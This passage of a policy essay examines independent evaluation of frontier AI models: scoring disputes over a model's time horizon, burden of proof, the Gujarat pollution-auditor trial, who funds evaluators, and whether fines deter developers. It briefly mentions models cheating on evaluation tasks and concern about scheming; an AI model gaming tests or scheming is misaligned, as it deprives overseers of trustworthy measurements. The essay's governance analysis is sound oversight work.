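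A developer could fairly object to a halt that depended on the wording of a prompt. METR itself thinks that its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the AISI researchers took the risk of scheming seriously, so they wanted better methods of testing for it, not an end to testing.

Lawmakers could handle the uncertainty by leaving a margin. If experts think a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 50 hours, a law could require safeguards from 10 hours. Sol would then be over the limit under all three scoring rules, so nobody would need to settle how to treat cheating before acting. But the 10-hour limit would probably also have covered Claude Opus 4.6, whose risk of catastrophe METR had judged to be very low. As Transformer points out, the estimate for that model is about the same as Sol's 11.3 hours. Extra monitoring for such a model might be reasonable,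 but a ban on releasing it would be hard to justify.

An outside finding is also harder to ignore if the rules say in advance what happens when a test is inconclusive. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an online essay, argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. Suppose an evaluator has a week to test a model and can't tell whether it is dangerous. The company can release the model if the evaluator has to prove danger. But if the company has to prove safety, as drug companies do, it can't release the model until there is better evidence. That gives it a reason to allow evaluators more time and access, whereas a company that doesn't have to prove safety benefits from a short or poorly equipped test.

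*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and says it is plausible that people should stop this kind of evaluation altogether. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that AI regulations do exist and that evaluators' work was often instrumental in getting them passed. That is a good reason to keep testing, but the essay's point about the burden of proof still holds, because most of those regulations let a developer release a model without an evaluator's approval.

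OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much the burden of proof can matter. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test whether the final version of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. If developers had to prove safety, AISI's statement that it could not verify the safeguards would be a reason to wait, but it had no legal effect on the release.

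Evaluation methods are still immature, which is a strong argument against halting a model automatically because of one score. It is a much weaker argument against requiring inexpensive safeguards early. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. A halt would need stronger evidence, such as several tests that agree, with scoring rules fixed before anyone sees the results.

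### The auditors of Gujarat

A sound test is of little use if the tester has reason to misreport the result. Some of the best evidence on this comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

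Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hired and paid. The regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants in the trial's control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the required tests cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. This suggests that some auditors reported measurements they never took.

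The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system, and the other half had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
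- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks at these plants were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

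The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not simply from better auditors joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This figure is less certain than the one for false reports. Several extremely dirty plants in the control group contributed to it, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, partly because the plants had a history of violations.

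The researchers can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the rules as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that each rule depended on the others. For example, auditors who faced re-checks but were still hired by the plants would benefit from a reputation for leniency.

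Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might not apply to other industries. The accuracy bonus would be harder to apply to AI evaluation than to pollution testing, where two teams can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their readings. Two careful evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol could report 11.3 hours and 270 hours without either making a mistake, so they would have to agree on a scoring rule before anyone could pay them for accuracy.

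Gujarat's experience is still a fairly clear warning for AI. The state could already withdraw auditors' certificates, much as the FRONTIER Act would let a US official revoke a verifier's licence, but false reporting was widespread while plants chose and paid their own auditors.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

AI evaluators work under conditions closer to Gujarat's old auditing system than to its new one, although some refuse developers' money and so avoid the old system's worst feature, which was that companies paid their own auditors.

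| Rule in the Gujarat trial | What it prevented | Current practice in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor | Developers choose their evaluators |
| Payment from a central fund | Auditors fearing the loss of a client | A mix of donations, free use of models and direct payment |
| Unannounced re-checks | False or careless reports | No routine system |
| Bonus for accuracy | Auditors gaining from careless work | No equivalent |

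METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. But developers give it what METR describes as a significant amount of free access to their models.

METR could perhaps buy that usage with donated money, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, argued that METR's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism, since Anthropic expanded METR's access five months after METR criticised the company's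 risk report. But that is only one case, and Anthropic had by then publicly promised to bring in evaluators.

METR's growing income partly addresses Gyges's complaint in September that METR was too small to check Anthropic. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC. The commitments may cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable. An organisation with that much money can more easily survive a quarrel with one developer.

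METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October, and six of them now work inside Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared the task to security audits of large organisations, where a small team finds real problems in the areas it has time to reach and leaves the rest unexamined. His objection applies to a claim that Anthropic is safe, which would require broad coverage. It matters less if METR finds a specific danger, because six people can be enough to prove that one problem exists.

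Small evaluators also have to protect the secrets they see. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a developer could cite incidents like these as a reason to share less.

Gyges also thought METR was too close to Anthropic socially. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees removes one financial tie, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't avoid. Neither rule can prevent friendships or stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. Some closeness may be unavoidable, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. The best protection is probably to publish enough evidence for strangers to check the conclusion, which is difficult when the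 evidence is confidential.

Other evaluators have stronger financial ties to developers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it would lose other business along with the evaluation contract.

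These ties are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, the criteria include having no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic said in September that it would fund Accenture because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

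AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its representative Miles Brundage said it took no compensation for an audit of DeepMind and suggested pooled industry funding, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Vals AI, by contrast, is a for-profit startup. CNBC reports that it has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. This investment can make it less dependent on any single customer, but its investors will eventually expect it to find paying customers.

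The evaluator Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that its field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. That is sensible for technical standards but risky for funding. Duflo and colleagues point out that companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

A central fund for AI evaluation need not be very expensive. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with annual revenue of €30 billion would raise €30 million a year, about twice METR's contributions in 2024. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do the same standard tests. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise in different risks. A public body, rather than the developer, could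 instead choose the evaluator for each assessment.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that creates a framework for independent verification organisations and another that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes such organisations and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on developers' money and start "rubber-stamping". A registry alone doesn't change who pays the auditors, though it makes them easier to identify.

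### When does a fine outweigh a delay?

Honest audits changed the behaviour of plants in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Duflo and colleagues expected a plant to clean up only if an honest report would cost it more than reducing its pollution. The results fit that expectation, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

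The same reasoning gives a simple condition for deterring an AI developer:

*p* × *F* > *G*

A developer that cares only about money will obey if the expected fine, *p* × *F*, is larger than *G*, what it gains by disobeying. *F* is the fine, and *p* is the probability that the developer is caught and fined.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of €30 billion, and a new model would increase it by 20%. An evaluator finds a problem that would take one month to fix. Waiting costs the developer a month of the extra revenue:

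*G* = €30 billion × 0.20 ÷ 12 = €500 million

The table compares that gain with the largest fines under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. For simplicity, it treats one dollar as one euro and assumes a single violation.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | €1 million | €900 million (3% of revenue) |
| Probability needed to deter a gain of €500 million | Impossible, even at 100% | 56% |
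| Probability needed if the gain is €250 million | Impossible, even at 100% | 28% |
| Longest delay that a certain fine would outweigh | About 1.4 hours | 54 days |

California's fine is far too small to deter the developer by itself. The fines would outweigh the cost of a one-month delay only if prosecutors were certain to prove more than 500 separate violations. The EU's fine could be large enough, but only if the developer expects the Commission to impose close to the maximum. If the Commission usually imposed half the maximum, the fine would be €450 million, and even a developer sure to be caught would lose less by paying it than by delaying.

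The €250 million row allows for the cost of running the model for customers, which the developer avoids by waiting. Some customers would also buy the model a month later, so the developer postpones part of the income instead of losing it.

The EU result depends on how much revenue the new model would add, not on the size of the company, because both the fine and the cost of waiting rise with revenue. If the model would increase revenue by more than 36%, one month of extra sales is worth more than the largest possible fine. That is a large increase for most companies but not implausible for a fast-growing AI developer.

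The probability *p* combines several steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an authority learns of the breach, a 50% chance that it can then prove the breach, and a 90% chance that it then imposes the full fine. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. The expected fine is €324 million, and disobeying is still profitable.

Better evaluation would raise the first two of those chances, because an embedded evaluator is more likely to notice a breach and a reliable test makes it easier to prove. If the chance of proof rose from 50% to 80%, the combined probability would be about 58%, just enough to deter the developer. A disputed result like Sol's would lower the probability, since the developer's lawyers could choose the scoring rule that put its model under the threshold.

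In Europe, some of this uncertainty disappears once the Commission itself asks a developer to withdraw a model. The Commission would know almost immediately if the developer refused, so the main questions would be whether the Commission imposed a large fine and whether the courts upheld it. In California, an outside finding matters only if it helps show that the developer broke its own framework.

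### What the calculation leaves out

A developer's **reputation** can suffer even if the company never pays a fine. A bank or hospital might stop using its models after an evaluator published a serious warning, and losing a few large customers could cost more than a month's delay. But bad publicity hurts the developer only if customers hear about the finding and believe it. Even then, they might stay with a developer whose model is much better than its rivals'.

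**Liability** could be far larger than any fine. If ignoring a warning created a 1% chance of €100 billion in damages, the expected cost would be €1 billion, twice the gain from releasing the model a month early. Victims could also use the published warning to show that the developer knew about the danger. However, a company can't pay more than it has, so damages deter it least from the largest disasters. If this developer would go bankrupt after paying €40 billion, its expected loss would be at most €400 million, less than the gain.

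A **court order** can remove the gain by making a company give up its profits, as California has asked a judge to do with OpenAI. It is also harder to treat as a business expense, because a judge can impose further penalties on a company that keeps disobeying. But by the time a court rules, the developer may have replaced the model that caused the problem.

**Employees** can make a finding hard for a developer to ignore, but only if they know about it. They have this influence because a developer depends on a small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Several researchers left Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI could threaten human survival. CNBC reports that Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace and embedded evaluators came afterwards, though this doesn't prove that the departures prompted it.

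These pressures may explain why developers sometimes do more than the fines would justify. OpenAI gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no fine depended on it. The calculation also leaves out the customers a developer could lose by waiting. If a rival releases a similar model during the month of delay, some customers may switch and never come back, so obeying could cost the developer far more than €500 million.
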